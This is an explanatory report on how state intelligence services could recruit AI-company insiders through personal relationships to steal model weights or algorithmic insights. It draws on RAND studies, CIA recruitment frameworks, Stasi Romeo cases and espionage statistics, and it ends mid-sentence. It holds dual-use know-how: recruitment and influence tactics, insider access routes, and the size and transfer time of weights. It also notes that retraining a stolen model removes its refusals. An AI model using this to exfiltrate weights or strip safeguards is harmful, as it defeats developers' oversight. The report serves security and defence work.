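# Recruiting AI Lab Insiders Through Personal Relationships: The Threat to Frontier Model Weights

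## What model weights are and how recruiters use relationships

Relationship-based recruitment means winning a person's secret cooperation through romance, friendship, family ties or professional patronage. Intelligence services have long used it on diplomats, soldiers, officials and each other's officers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build frontier models (the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their time), now hold secrets that states may want just as much. A state can try to get those secrets by breaking into a company's network or by recruiting an insider, someone who already has legitimate access to the company's systems, premises or knowledge.

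### Weights, and why a copy is close to the finished product

A large language model is a very long calculation. The computer turns text into numbers, combines them with a huge set of stored numbers through multiplication and addition, and predicts the next fragment of a word. The stored numbers, called weights, start out random. During training, the company's computers run an enormous amount of text through the calculation, compare each prediction with what came next in the text, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. By the end, the weights hold what the model has learned, and the program that uses them is small by comparison.

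Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Both models are old now, but this gap in cost is why theft is attractive. Someone who copies the weights does not need the training chips, the training data or the accumulated engineering. They need only the architecture, which is the layout of the calculations, and computers to run the model. RAND thought an attacker might work out the architecture from the weights.

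The owner also loses control of a stolen copy, as Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A company can monitor how customers use its service and cut off anyone who misuses it, but it can't do either with a stolen copy on someone else's machines. Further training can remove the refusals that the company trained into the model. Rodriguez raised the objection that a newer model soon overtakes any stolen one. Nevo agreed that this matters in a race between countries, though he thought a theft might still give the thief years of advantage. He argued that if a model could help someone do serious harm, it hardly matters that its maker has a better one a few months later.

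How big is the thing to steal? Storage is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up. Developers seldom publish the first figure, so take a round one trillion, with each weight in a common two-byte format:

10¹² weights × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

A portable drive that fits in a coat pocket holds 2 terabytes. Sending that much data, 16 trillion bits, over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two, with some loss of precision, halves the size and the transfer time. Running the model requires more hardware, since 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each would only just hold the two-byte version. Those chips would be a major expense for a lone thief but not for a state.

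RAND also put frontier models in the terabyte range and said their size helps defenders, because a transfer that large is easier to notice, or to block by limiting how much data can leave the network. But someone could still carry the weights out on a pocket drive, so a company can't rely on monitoring the network alone.

### Algorithmic insights, which a conversation can carry

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the work on weights, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. This is nearly a threefold gain each year.

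A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on an insight. A stolen insight is less useful to a thief than stolen weights, because the thief still has to find the chips, data and staff to train a model with it.

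This difference probably determines what is worth asking for when a recruiter works through personal ties. Someone with the right permissions has to copy weights deliberately, and doing so may leave a record, whereas a researcher can reveal an insight over dinner while believing he is only having an ordinary conversation about work.

### Planted, recruited, coerced and unwitting insiders

Planted insiders work for the adversary before they join the company. RAND calls this candidate placement and regards it as costly but reliable. Because many employers select on similar criteria, an intelligence service can train people first and choose the company later. Nevo's example was Kim Philby, who rose high in British intelligence after Soviet intelligence recruited him as a student at Cambridge. AI companies already see a cruder version. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*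 (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic, before listing its shares in November 2026, told US regulators that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them. Some such applicants are after the salary, so a false name does not prove espionage.

Recruited insiders join a lab honestly and agree to help later. According to Nevo, a competent intelligence service pretends that its request serves a cause the target already believes in. An employee who wants AI to be open to everyone might meet an organisation with that aim, one who wants more transparency might meet a journalist, and one who fears the technology might meet someone who says that leaks will slow it down. The officer need not reveal that any country is behind the request, so the insider may know that he is breaking his employer's rules without knowing whom he is helping. Employers tend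 to imagine a stranger offering millions for a betrayal and to trust their staff to refuse, but Nevo thinks this picture misleads them because a skilled recruiter doesn't present the request as a betrayal.

Coerced insiders act because someone threatens them or their relatives. The adversary may have leverage from the start, as when a state can jail someone's parents, or may create it by coaxing the target into small breaches and then threatening to report them. Anthropic also warned in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join, Constantin noted.

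Unwitting insiders do not know they are helping anyone. They may talk too freely at a conference or let a guest near a work laptop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider employees' sharing of sensitive details in casual or social conversation a major risk to insights, and one that technical controls alone cannot address.

### The recruitment cycle as the target meets it

Officers of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) learn recruitment as a six-step cycle. Randy Burkett's 2013 article in the agency's journal, *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, lists the steps as spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and finally turning the source over to another officer or ending contact. Most accounts describe the officer's side of the cycle, but to the target, nothing seems to be going on for much of it.

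During spotting, the target notices at most a job advertisement. Eric O'Neill, who hunted spies for the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), recalls in Spies, Lies & Cybercrime's *The Spy In Your Inbox* that his team watched for government employees who went out to lunch with their badges showing, because a foreign officer might spot them the same way. A professional networking profile now reveals more than a badge did. In a June 2026 bulletin, IC3's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said that Chinese military intelligence officers pose online as consultants or personnel firms, advertise for analysts, and rank the résumés by likely access to sensitive information. Beijing has repeatedly rejected such claims as fabrication and slander, according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security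 alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

To the target, assessment feels like someone taking an interest in them. Online, it is a video interview that includes some questions about the applicant's contacts in government. In person, it can feel like a lucky meeting. In *How To Avoid Honeypots*, Uriel Epshtein (2026) describes meeting a Ukrainian woman at a European conference in 2023, when he ran an organisation that sent aid to Ukraine. She loved his travel stories and wanted to hear all about his work and his chairman, the former chess champion Garry Kasparov. They met again more than once. He noticed some warning signs but at first reasoned them away. Epshtein now calls her a Russian agent, though this is his own judgement, based on his own account.

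In the development stage, the officer turns the acquaintance into a relationship the target values. Burkett describes the officer moving from "associate" to "friend", and later to sounding board and confidant, until the target feels that hardly anyone else understands him. The two exchange small favours. In O'Neill's invented example, George, a lonely defence contractor in the middle of a divorce, spends weeks drinking with Anatoly, who claims to be a Ukrainian businessman. Anatoly then turns up dishevelled and says he is about to lose his job and face deportation. He mentions a list of companies only after George asks whether he can help. The story follows a rule from American wartime training in 1942, which Burkett reprints, that any concrete suggestion in the early stages should come from the target.

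Recruiters may make an open and somewhat urgent proposal. Often, though, they proceed in steps, each slightly worse than the one before, and the target could not say afterwards when the recruitment happened. In IC3's account, recruits first write a trial report on a harmless subject such as trade. They are then told that the client needs more privileged material, and the conversation moves to an encrypted app. They earn from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report, often paid from the account of someone they have never met. The agencies wrote mainly for government and military staff but addressed the warning to anyone with classified or privileged information. The same steps could also work on an engineer whom a "consultancy" pays to explain industry trends.

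Handling begins once the source is supplying information. The handler, the officer or go-between who directs the source, sets tasks and teaches precautions. The source leads a double life on top of a full-time job. It is mostly dull and wearing, and Burkett says that many sources burn out. The personal bond helps to keep them going. Jerry O'Shea, a former senior intelligence officer, recalls in Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* that he prayed with an agent from a country that did not allow religion, and that this became part of their bond. Such a bond makes the last stage delicate, because a source who agreed for the sake of a friend has to accept a stranger in the friend's place. An adversary who wants only one copy of one set of weights may never reach that stage.

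### Two accounts of motive: MICE and RASCLS

The older account of why people spy uses the mnemonic MICE, for money, ideology, compromise and ego. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for an estimated $2.7 million, is the standard example of spying for money. Ana Montes, an American defence analyst, spied out of ideology. She opposed US policy in Central America and spied for Cuba for about 16 years while living only on her government salary. Compromise means blackmail, including the honey trap, a romantic or sexual relationship begun or used to get secrets or leverage. Ego includes vanity and resentment, such as that of an officer passed over for promotion.

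Burkett thinks that MICE is no longer useful, and his main example is Ames. In 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, planning to make a single sale for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the Soviet counterintelligence chief there, paid him and made no threats. He told Ames that the Soviets' only concern was his safety, and asked how they could protect him without knowing who was in a position to expose him. Ames wrote out a list of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union. Money explains why he went to the embassy, but not why he wrote the list. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer whose motive would also be classified as money under MICE, worked for a CIA man who reminded him strongly of his older brother.

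In place of MICE, Burkett offers RASCLS, after six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's 1984 book *Influence*.

| Principle | The human tendency | How a recruiter uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel bound to return a favour | Gives refreshments, advice, help with a visa |
| Authority | People defer to standing and expertise | Looks official or successful; hints at the power to hire |
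| Scarcity | People want what may soon be gone | Presents the offer as a passing chance to act on one's beliefs |
| Commitment and consistency | People try to match what they have already said and done | Gets agreement on something harmless, then an internal phone directory |
| Liking | People warm to those who resemble and praise them | Finds shared hobbies and family circumstances; flatters |
| Social proof | Unsure people copy others | Mentions earlier sources who did the same |

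The principle of commitment and consistency matters most in slow cases. Burkett illustrates it with the Korean War, when Chinese interrogators persuaded captured American airmen to concede that life in the United States was not perfect, then had them write the point down, expand on it and defend it. Some of them came to believe, for a time, that they had committed war crimes. Reciprocation can also be triggered by a concession. A Boy Scout once asked Cialdini to buy a five-dollar circus ticket and, when he hesitated, a one-dollar chocolate bar. Cialdini bought two bars, although he does not like chocolate, because the smaller request felt like a concession that he ought to match.

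Burkett bases his case for RASCLS on decades of experiments in social psychology. However, experiments with items such as chocolate bars involve much lower stakes than treason, and his evidence that the principles also apply to espionage is his reinterpretation of old cases. MICE lists what might make a person willing to spy, while RASCLS describes how a recruiter acts on it, so RASCLS is better suited to a study of relationships. It also widens the range of possible targets, because people without debts, grievances or guilty secrets still return favours and like people who like them.

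Burkett and Nevo seem to disagree about coercion. In Burkett's experience, people under threat make poor agents who are resentful and tend to do the minimum, and CIA training discourages coercion. Nevo expects most employees would give in if a state threatened to torture their families. Burkett has in mind sources who must produce intelligence for years, but stealing weights might require a coerced employee to make only one copy.

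### The types of relationship

Romance includes both the honey trap and a sincere relationship that an intelligence service later exploits. It gets most of the attention, but Aaron Brown, a former senior CIA officer, told TechCrunch that he considers friendship the older and more common approach, as the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reported in *Експерти*. Friendship here means a tie without romance or formal business, such as George's with Anatoly.

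Recruiters can use family ties by having a relative make the request or by pressuring the insider through a relative within a state's reach. Professional patronage is a relationship with someone who can advance the insider's career, such as a mentor, client, job recruiter, investor or academic host. RAND identifies professional relationships as a common way to gain access, with the adversary using a false identity and an attractive proposal as cover.

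An appeal to a homeland invokes the target's duty to a country of birth or ancestry. It is more an argument than a relationship, but it usually comes through a compatriot, an old classmate or a relative, and it can be sincere on both sides. In practice the types overlap, so a former professor may be a patron, friend and compatriot at once.

### What an AI company insider could supply

The most valuable thing a recruiter can obtain is a copy of the weights. Few employees should be able to make one, since most work with a model does not require full read access to its weights.

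Credentials are easier to get. A password or login token lets an outsider act under the insider's name, and the insider may never find out. Physical access to a work device can serve the same purpose. RAND's researchers list guests and one-night stands among the people who can get near such a device in an employee's home, and a partner or close friend needs no pretext to be there. Nevo pointed to an ordinary-looking USB cable, sold for $180, that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it's plugged into.

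An insider can also supply knowledge of training methods, the model's architecture, the layout of the security system, and the names of the people who hold permissions. RAND noted that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take away.

Finally, an insider can introduce a recruiter to other people. The wartime instructors whom Burkett quotes listed a mutual friend among the ways to approach a new source, and expected to find their first recruits among people who already passed them information. This is why a recruiter might spend months on someone who has never worked with a model. Сизов reported that anyone with access to confidential information can be a target, from board members to executives' assistants. An assistant without server permissions may still know which engineers have them, which of those engineers are unhappy, and where they go after work.

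## Cold War files and memoirs on recruitment through romance, friendship and family

East Germany left the fullest evidence on recruitment through romance. Its foreign intelligence service, the Hauptverwaltung Aufklärung (HVA), was part of the Stasi, the ministry for state security. Markus Wolf ran the HVA for about 35 years. From the mid-1950s, he sent men to West Germany to court women who worked in government offices. Histories of the programme call the men Romeos and the women Juliets.

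HVA officers destroyed almost all their files in the first half of 1990, the historian Georg Herbstritt writes in *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter von Stasi und Securitate in der Bundesrepublik* (2017). Researchers have had to rely on papers in other Stasi departments, later trials, and theses that officers wrote at the Stasi's own university. In one 1974 thesis, Colonels Rudolf Genschow and Otto Wendel reviewed attempts to get spies into the West German chancellery. The German journal Zwie-Gespräch (1994) published a summary. Gunnar Take, a historian at Stuttgart University, later spent years matching the code names to real people, and the NZ Herald reported his findings.

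### How the Romeo programme worked

*Romeo Spies*, a history feature on the CIA's website, reports that recruiters rejected 99 percent of candidates and mostly chose well-educated men between 25 and 35 with old-fashioned manners. The first Romeos whom Take identified did not fit this profile. Albert Weissbach had trained as a baker and had become frightened on his only trial mission. Herbert Söhler was an estate agent in his fifties and a former Nazi officer whom the air force had discharged in disgrace before the war. Selection may have become stricter later, but Wolf seems to have cared less about a man's looks or record than about whether a particular woman would like him.

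The women were rarely senior. Wolf thought that secretaries, telephonists and filing clerks often saw more of a government's business than the men they worked for. Many of them were single, badly paid and overqualified, and Bonn, the capital, had about 10,000 more women than men. The Stasi also looked for officials with money troubles. A lawyer code-named "Weide" revived an old civil servants' association and arranged cheap loans for officials in need. Zwie-Gespräch reports that officers in East Berlin wrote the long questionnaire applicants had to fill in.

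Wolf found Margarete Breitbach, secretary to Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's personal assistant, through her colleague Erna Knaupmeier, a widowed telephonist at the chancellery. Weissbach was already courting Knaupmeier, and the couple took Breitbach along on a day trip. Weissbach reported that Breitbach dressed well, liked to dance and was confident in company. The Stasi noted that she preferred older men with money, and Wolf chose Söhler to match. In March 1956 Söhler followed her to a spa town and arranged to run into her at a local inn, where she was with another middle-aged admirer. He got along with both of them. Back in Bonn he asked her out, and on one of their first dates he took her flying over the city.

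Courtships were usually long. Weissbach knew Knaupmeier for about a year before they became lovers, and Romeos often waited several years before asking for anything classified. Some visited only every few weeks, claiming business abroad, so that the women would miss them. Others moved faster. A divorced translator at the American embassy met her Romeo in July 1977 and was engaged to him three months later.

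The HVA did not let its Romeo agents marry their targets, because West German authorities investigated anyone who wanted to marry an official with access to secrets. When a former nun refused to sleep with her Romeo outside marriage, the Stasi staged a wedding in Copenhagen, with agents playing the priest and the groom's mother. According to the CIA, a secretary code-named "Inge" learned only after her arrest in 1977 that her wedding had been a hoax.

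Söhler asked Breitbach to spy in 1959, three years after the meeting at the inn. He invited her to Switzerland, where he had been in hospital with pneumonia. Romeos usually chose a neutral country for this conversation in case they had to leave quickly. He told her that he was a Red Army agent and so ill that he had to go to the Soviet Union for treatment. He said nobody would believe she hadn't known, so her only option was to accept Soviet protection. Three days later he asked her to put her love in writing to reassure his superiors, and said they would also need telegrams, reports, gossip and the names of the chancellor's visitors. She agreed. Söhler actually worked for the Stasi and had already been passing on what he learned from her boss, whom he had befriended.

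Once a woman had agreed to help, the requests could extend to her career. One Romeo met a 19-year-old secretary on a language course in Paris and told her who he was. She transferred at his suggestion to the office in Bonn that deciphered telegrams from West German embassies, and she carried documents out in her bag. He later met Inge. The East Germans paid for her French and shorthand lessons, and she then got a job in the chancellery, where she stayed late to photograph documents.

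Of the 15 spies identified in the chancellery between 1949 and 1989, 12 worked for the Stasi, and most of them were Juliets. The embassy translator passed on thousands of secret documents over 12 years. But good access did not always yield useful intelligence, and Weissbach seems to have delivered little. Söhler learned that two of Adenauer's senior officials were illegally spying on the chancellor's domestic opponents. East Berlin used the discovery as propaganda, which Bonn easily dismissed. Breitbach supplied minor information for a few months, then left her job and married a former boyfriend.

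### Gabriele Gast

Gabriele Gast became the most senior woman in West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. Her recruitment began in 1968, while she was working on her doctorate and had no secrets to give. On a research visit to East Germany, she met a man who said he was a mechanic. They spent the summer together, and then he told her he worked for East German intelligence, which fascinated her. She went home but returned every three months to see him and train as a spy, and they became engaged.

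Gast joined the BND as a political analyst in 1973, five years after they met. Werner Großmann, who oversaw the early stages for the Stasi and later succeeded Wolf, wrote in his memoir that he was involved in the contact with her, her recruitment and her placement in the BND, according to an extract from the publisher Eulenspiegel. If he is right, the HVA recruited her as a student and then waited years for her to gain access to valuable intelligence.

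At the BND she photographed documents when nobody was looking and hid the film in fake deodorant bottles. At first she left the bottles in the toilet tanks of trains from Munich to East Germany. That proved risky, so she began passing the material to a female courier in the changing rooms of a Munich swimming pool. Wolf took personal charge of the case. When Großmann became head of the HVA in 1986 and asked to meet her, she declined.

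In 1990, as the two German states prepared to unite, a senior HVA officer gave her name to the West Germans to secure immunity for himself. Police arrested her at the Austrian border on her way to a last meeting with her handlers. A Bavarian court sentenced her in 1991 to six years and nine months in prison.

Accounts of her motive differ. The CIA says she fell in love with the excitement of espionage rather than with the man. Herbstritt observes that Großmann stresses political conviction in his account of his own career. Neither source is neutral, since the CIA tells the story as a Valentine's Day feature and Großmann was defending his service. The romance brought her to East German intelligence, but it does not by itself explain her 17 years of work inside the BND.

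### A marine, a student, an FBI agent and a telephonist

Four other cases varied widely in how the insider met the recruiter and in how quickly secrets followed.

| Insider | Tie | First contact to first secret | Likely motive | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margarete Breitbach | Lover | Three years to the open request | Love, and fear of blame | She left her job and married someone else |
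| Gabriele Gast | Lover, then fiancé | At least five years | Excitement, conviction and love, in disputed shares | An HVA officer betrayed her |
| Clayton Lonetree | Girlfriend | A few months | Infatuation, admiration for the KGB, cash | He confessed and served nine years |
| Ana Montes | Fellow student | A little over a year | Anger at US policy in Latin America | Arrest in 2001 and a 25-year sentence |
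| James Smith | Lover, who was also his source | Not established, at most nine years | Affection and misplaced trust | Guilty plea to a false statement, probation |
| Erna Knaupmeier | Partner | No known request for secrets | None | She reported him and kept her job |

Sergeant Clayton Lonetree was a marine guard at the American embassy in Moscow. In autumn 1985 he met Violetta Seina, a Soviet employee of the embassy, in a metro station. *United States v. Lonetree*, the U.S. Navy-Marine Corps Court of Military Review's 1990 ruling on his appeal, puts "chance" in quotation marks when describing the meeting. The court noted that he was a loner who had often expressed admiration for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. It thought the KGB had chosen him because both the affair and the politics would appeal to him.

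Early in 1986 Seina introduced Lonetree to "Uncle Sasha", a KGB officer. Lonetree identified covert American agents and handed over floor plans of the embassies in Moscow and Vienna. He admitted supplying information for cash, according to a 1991 news report, *Lonetree, US Marine Convicted of Spying Appeals*. In December 1986 he turned himself in to a CIA officer in Vienna. A court-martial sentenced him to 30 years, but after several reductions he left prison in 1996, according to ClearanceJobs' *The Honeytrap That Ensnared One Marine in a Sexpionage Case* (2022). Prosecutors had also accused him of leading Soviet agents through the Moscow embassy, but they dropped that charge, and investigators later concluded that he had never done so.

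One of Lonetree's offences was failing to report his contacts with Soviet citizens, so he already had something to hide from his superiors by the time anyone asked him for secrets. A strict rule against such relationships can therefore help a recruiter if employees expect punishment for admitting to one.

Ana Montes, the American analyst who spied for Cuba, came to Cuban intelligence through a classmate at Johns Hopkins University. According to the Defense Department inspector general's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), the classmate apparently knew that Montes opposed US policy in Latin America. In summer 1984 the classmate asked Montes to meet friends who needed Spanish news articles about Nicaragua translated into English. That December Montes had dinner in New York with a Cuban intelligence official and agreed without hesitation to help.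 She visited Cuba secretly in March 1985 and joined the Defense Intelligence Agency that September.

Montes always maintained that the Cubans played no part in her choice of employer, but during plea negotiations her own lawyer told prosecutors that the Cubans had steered her towards the agency and helped with the application. Stabroek News' *US announces espionage charge against former government lawyer* (2013) reported that prosecutors, in an indictment unsealed that year, alleged that the classmate who befriended Montes at Johns Hopkins and took her to New York was Marta Rita Velazquez. Velazquez was living in Sweden and has not stood trial.

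In the Katrina Leung case, the insider was a professional spy-handler, the FBI agent James Smith. In 1982 he recruited Leung, a Los Angeles businesswoman, to report on China. They soon began an affair that lasted about two decades, and the FBI paid her about $1.7 million. In 1991 Smith learned that she was also in unauthorised contact with Chinese intelligence. He confronted her, accepted her explanation and kept her on. Prosecutors later alleged that she had copied classified papers from the briefcase he brought to her house. A judge dismissed the charges against Leung before trial in 2005 because of prosecutorial misconduct. She later pleaded guilty to making a false statement and to a tax offence. Smith pleaded guilty to making a false statement about the affair, and both received probation.

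Smith was supposed to notice signs that Leung was unreliable, but he had a strong personal reason to explain them away. The Justice Department inspector general's *Review of the FBI's Handling and Oversight of FBI Asset Katrina Leung* (2006) recommended that the FBI keep red flags, derogatory reports and anomalies about a source together in one part of the file. It also recommended that headquarters continue its own reviews of whether sources could be trusted, so that the judgement did not rest with the handler alone.

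Knaupmeier, the chancellery telephonist, told her superiors about Weissbach when the relationship became intimate, as security officers ask employees to do. They checked his background and found nothing, because he had taken his stepfather's surname. In 1962 the Stasi feared that his cover was about to fail and called him home. He lured Knaupmeier and her son to Antwerp and begged them to come east with him, without saying why. She refused and later reported his disappearance, and her employers did not punish her. By then the relationship had given the HVA its introduction to Breitbach, even though Knaupmeier had never agreed to help.

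### What the memoirs and trial records leave out

Wolf was good at publicity, and his 1997 memoir, *Man Without a Face*, did much to make the Romeos famous. In it he admitted that his methods had hurt people but said he was "running an intelligence service, not a lonely-hearts club." Take's research makes it possible to check at least one of the stories. The CIA and Wolf both describe "Felix", supposedly the first Romeo. In the CIA's version, he was an engineering student who waited at a bus stop to meet "Norma", a chancellery secretary. She passed him secrets and they lived together for several years, until he vanished after a source warned the HVA that he was under suspicion.

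Like Felix, Weissbach was in Bonn in the 1950s, had a long relationship with a chancellery employee and disappeared after a warning. They are probably the same man. If so, the popular version wrongly calls him a student and his girlfriend a spy, when he was a baker and she reported him.

Trial records are a better source, though they have their own gaps. Herbstritt studied the prosecutions of about 500 West Germans charged in the 1990s with working for the Stasi. Because motive affected the sentence, defendants tried to make their motives look good, and prosecutors often argued for worse ones. Limitation periods also kept older cases out of court, so these trials reveal little about the Romeos' early years. Former agents who published memoirs were mostly those who still believed they had done the right thing.

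Failed approaches are the hardest to count. The CIA says that many women ended the relationship when the man asked them to spy, but gives no figure. It also mentions an interpreter at NATO's command centre in Paris who fell for a Romeo posing as a Danish intelligence officer after three others had failed with her, but one case isn't enough to estimate a success rate. *Anonymous Secretary Stars as Spy*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that West German officials tried to prevent such recruitments by showing government secretaries a film in which a woman described how she had come to spy for a lover. Any women who sent a suitor away after watching it would not appear in court records.

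### Was romance the cause?

The spying often stopped when the lover left, as we would expect if love was the main reason for it. According to the CIA, women who had fallen for a Romeo usually refused his replacement, while those who enjoyed espionage itself often accepted one. Breitbach lasted only a few months with a new handler.

The 1974 thesis gives a fuller example of a secretary, code-named "Schneider", who began an affair with an agent called "Renner" and signed a written commitment to the Stasi. When she wanted to marry him, the Stasi replaced him with a man who did not suit her, then with a third, "Schade", whose orders were to restore a personal relationship. He succeeded, and for a long time she was a reliable source in the chancellery. Then Schade lost an identity card at a hiding place, and his photograph appeared in West German newspapers. Schneider was frightened and wanted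 to quit. Her sister, whom Schade had also recruited, took over her job but soon stopped spying too, under Schneider's influence. According to Zwie-Gespräch, Genschow and Wendel concluded that a young woman might give up her own needs for a higher cause, but that human nature almost always proved stronger.

Schneider's case is ambiguous evidence, because the lover's exposure also put her in danger. Montes offers a clearer contrast. In about 1988 she fell out with the friend who had recruited her, and the Cubans reassured her that they still trusted her. She had her own reasons to continue, and she spied for them until 2001.

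The Stasi wanted long-term sources, so a woman who lost interest after a few months disappointed it. But a few months could be long enough to obtain a single copy of a model's weights.

Romance accounted for a small share of the Stasi's recruitment in the West. Herbstritt estimates that it had about 12,000 West German collaborators over 40 years, a quarter of them women. The NZ Herald reports at least 40 "Juliets", women recruited through romance, in the West German government. In the trials Herbstritt studied, most people had begun out of political conviction, such as a wish for peace or unease about former Nazis in office. About 15 percent had begun purely for money. Others followed a parent or another relative who already worked for the Stasi, much as the atomic spy David Greenglass followed his brother-in-law. Only four of roughly 500 had agreed under genuine blackmail, which fits Burkett's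 view that coercion is a poor way to recruit.

Motives also changed after recruitment. Conviction tended to fade as people tired of the secrecy and the fear of arrest, and 80 to 90 percent eventually accepted payments beyond their expenses. Handlers encouraged them to take the money and, where possible, to sign for it, so the Stasi could end up holding signed receipts from people who had begun out of love or belief.

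## Counts of convicted spies and the measured value of what agents stole

The Stasi's files show that relationships worked on particular people, but not how often spies start that way. The fullest answer for the United States is in Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), a study of 209 American citizens for PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. It is the fourth in a series that began in 1992 with a study of 117.

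### How 209 Americans began spying

Herbig's database includes people who were never convicted of espionage, as long as there was clear evidence that they had spied or tried to. Some defected or killed themselves before trial, some received immunity, and others pleaded guilty to lesser offenses such as mishandling documents. Her coders worked mostly from newspapers, biographies and other published accounts. In 54 of the 209 cases, the authorities intervened before the person had passed anything on.

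| Spying began | People | Volunteered | Recruited | Recruiter: foreign service | Recruiter: friend | Recruiter: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 34 | 33 | 26 | 5 | 2 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 47 | 27 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 39 | 27 | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| All | 209 | 120 | 87 | 57 | 22 | 8 |

Of the spies known to have either volunteered or been recruited, which excludes two people, 58 percent volunteered and 42 percent were recruited. Friends and relatives brought in about a third of the recruits. Their share rose from 21 percent in the first period to more than 40 percent in each of the later two, but these shares represent only seven, twelve and eleven people.

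These categories probably understate the role of relationships. A case in the "foreign service" column may still have depended on a friendship. Herbig describes how Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for a Chinese official, befriended a Pentagon weapons analyst named Gregg Bergersen. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for his gambling in Las Vegas and talked of making him a partner in a consulting firm. Bergersen thought his information was going to Taiwan. Herbig lists money as his first motive and the wish to please a generous friend as another. Volunteers can also come to depend on a handler. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who volunteered to spy for Moscow, wrote "I hate silence" to his Russian handlers after a missed contact.

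Money was the only or main motive for 44 percent of those who began spying before 1980, 63 percent of those who began in the 1980s and 37 percent of those who began later. Loyalty to another country or cause rose to 35 percent in the last group. Coercion was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began before 1980, which fits Herbstritt's finding that the Stasi's West German agents had seldom been blackmailed. Herbig thinks that threats to relatives behind the Iron Curtain and threats to expose someone as gay lost their force.

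The motive closest to recruitment through personal relationships is what Herbig calls ingratiation, the wish to win or keep another person's favour. It was seldom the main motive, but if secondary motives count, it played a part for 22 of the 67 people who began spying after 1989, compared with 6 of the 68 who began before 1980. Examples include women who helped a husband or lover to spy, and a son who carried messages to the Russians for his imprisoned father. Most of those who spied for this reason told themselves they were helping someone. Coders inferred all of this from published accounts rather than interviews, and Herbig calls the ranking of motives subjective.

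Herbig also recorded events in spies' lives during the six months before they began spying. Sixty-eight were reportedly in trouble with debt. Twenty had marital problems, 20 had started an affair, 19 had separated or divorced, 11 had just become engaged or married, and 10 had a new partner. One person can appear in several categories, and much of the information is missing, so the true figures may be higher. A larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. Many people with security clearances have debts or divorces and never spy, and without knowing how many, nobody can say how much more likely a divorce makes spying.

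Some of the trends reflect changes in whom prosecutors targeted. After 2001, they charged more people as unregistered foreign agents, and after 2009 they pursued far more leakers. This helps to explain why 44 percent of the latest group held no current security clearance when they began. For a technology company, the database's main limitation is that Herbig classes only one of the 209 as a case of economic espionage. The database also leaves out foreign nationals. Kuo's employee and lover, Yu Xin Kang, went to prison for carrying his material to Beijing, but she isn't among the 209 because she was a Chinese citizen.

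### Counts of Chinese espionage

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, does count foreign nationals and thefts from companies. Its list has 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage directed at the United States since 2000. The list excludes spying on American firms inside China, attempts to smuggle controlled goods, and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property. Where CSIS could identify the actor and the aim, 54 percent of incidents were attempts to acquire commercial technology and 46 percent involved hacking. Only 10 percent, or about 22 entries at most, involved non-Chinese actors, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited.

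Each entry on the CSIS list counts once, whatever its scale, so the totals don't show that hacking is several times more productive than recruitment. One entry is a hacking campaign against 72 organisations, and another is the arrest of Benjamin Bishop for passing classified information to a Chinese national with whom he was romantically involved. The list also seems to count some events twice, since the same theft of Space Shuttle data appears under April 2005 and April 2006, and the same intrusions at 23 gas pipeline companies appear under June 2012 and February 2013. CSIS calls the list incomplete and more anecdotal than it would like.

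CSIS says that China's traditional recruitment usually relies on sex or money, but it gives no figures for either. It also says that Chinese nationals with close family in China are easier to coerce. Herbig's data can't be used to test that claim because they cover only Americans.

The House Committee on Homeland Security's more recent *Threat Snapshot* (2025) lists more than 60 cases on American soil in four years. It includes the repression of dissidents abroad and obstruction of justice, so the difference between its total and the earlier tally's does not show a trend.

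### Why arrests give a distorted sample

Herbig acknowledges that there are undoubtedly more cases than the public knows about. Her percentages may not hold for those cases, because there is good reason to doubt that the unknown spies resemble the known ones. Fifty-eight of her volunteers began by contacting a foreign embassy, although the press has widely reported that the FBI watches the embassies spies are most likely to contact and tries to tap their phones. Volunteers also get caught in stings. When Robert Hoffman, a retired submarine specialist, advertised online for companionship, an undercover FBI agent answered and courted him for five months. The FBI then sent him a letter supposedly from "Vladimir" in Russia, and he agreed to help within hours. Someone recruited gradually by a friend never has to contact an embassy or answer a stranger's letter.

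Suppose a country has 100 volunteer spies and 100 recruited ones, and its police catch 60 percent of the volunteers but 30 percent of the recruits. The court records will show 60 volunteers and 30 recruits. A researcher relying on those records will report that recruits account for a third of all spies, when they account for half.

The same arithmetic works backwards from Herbig's figures:

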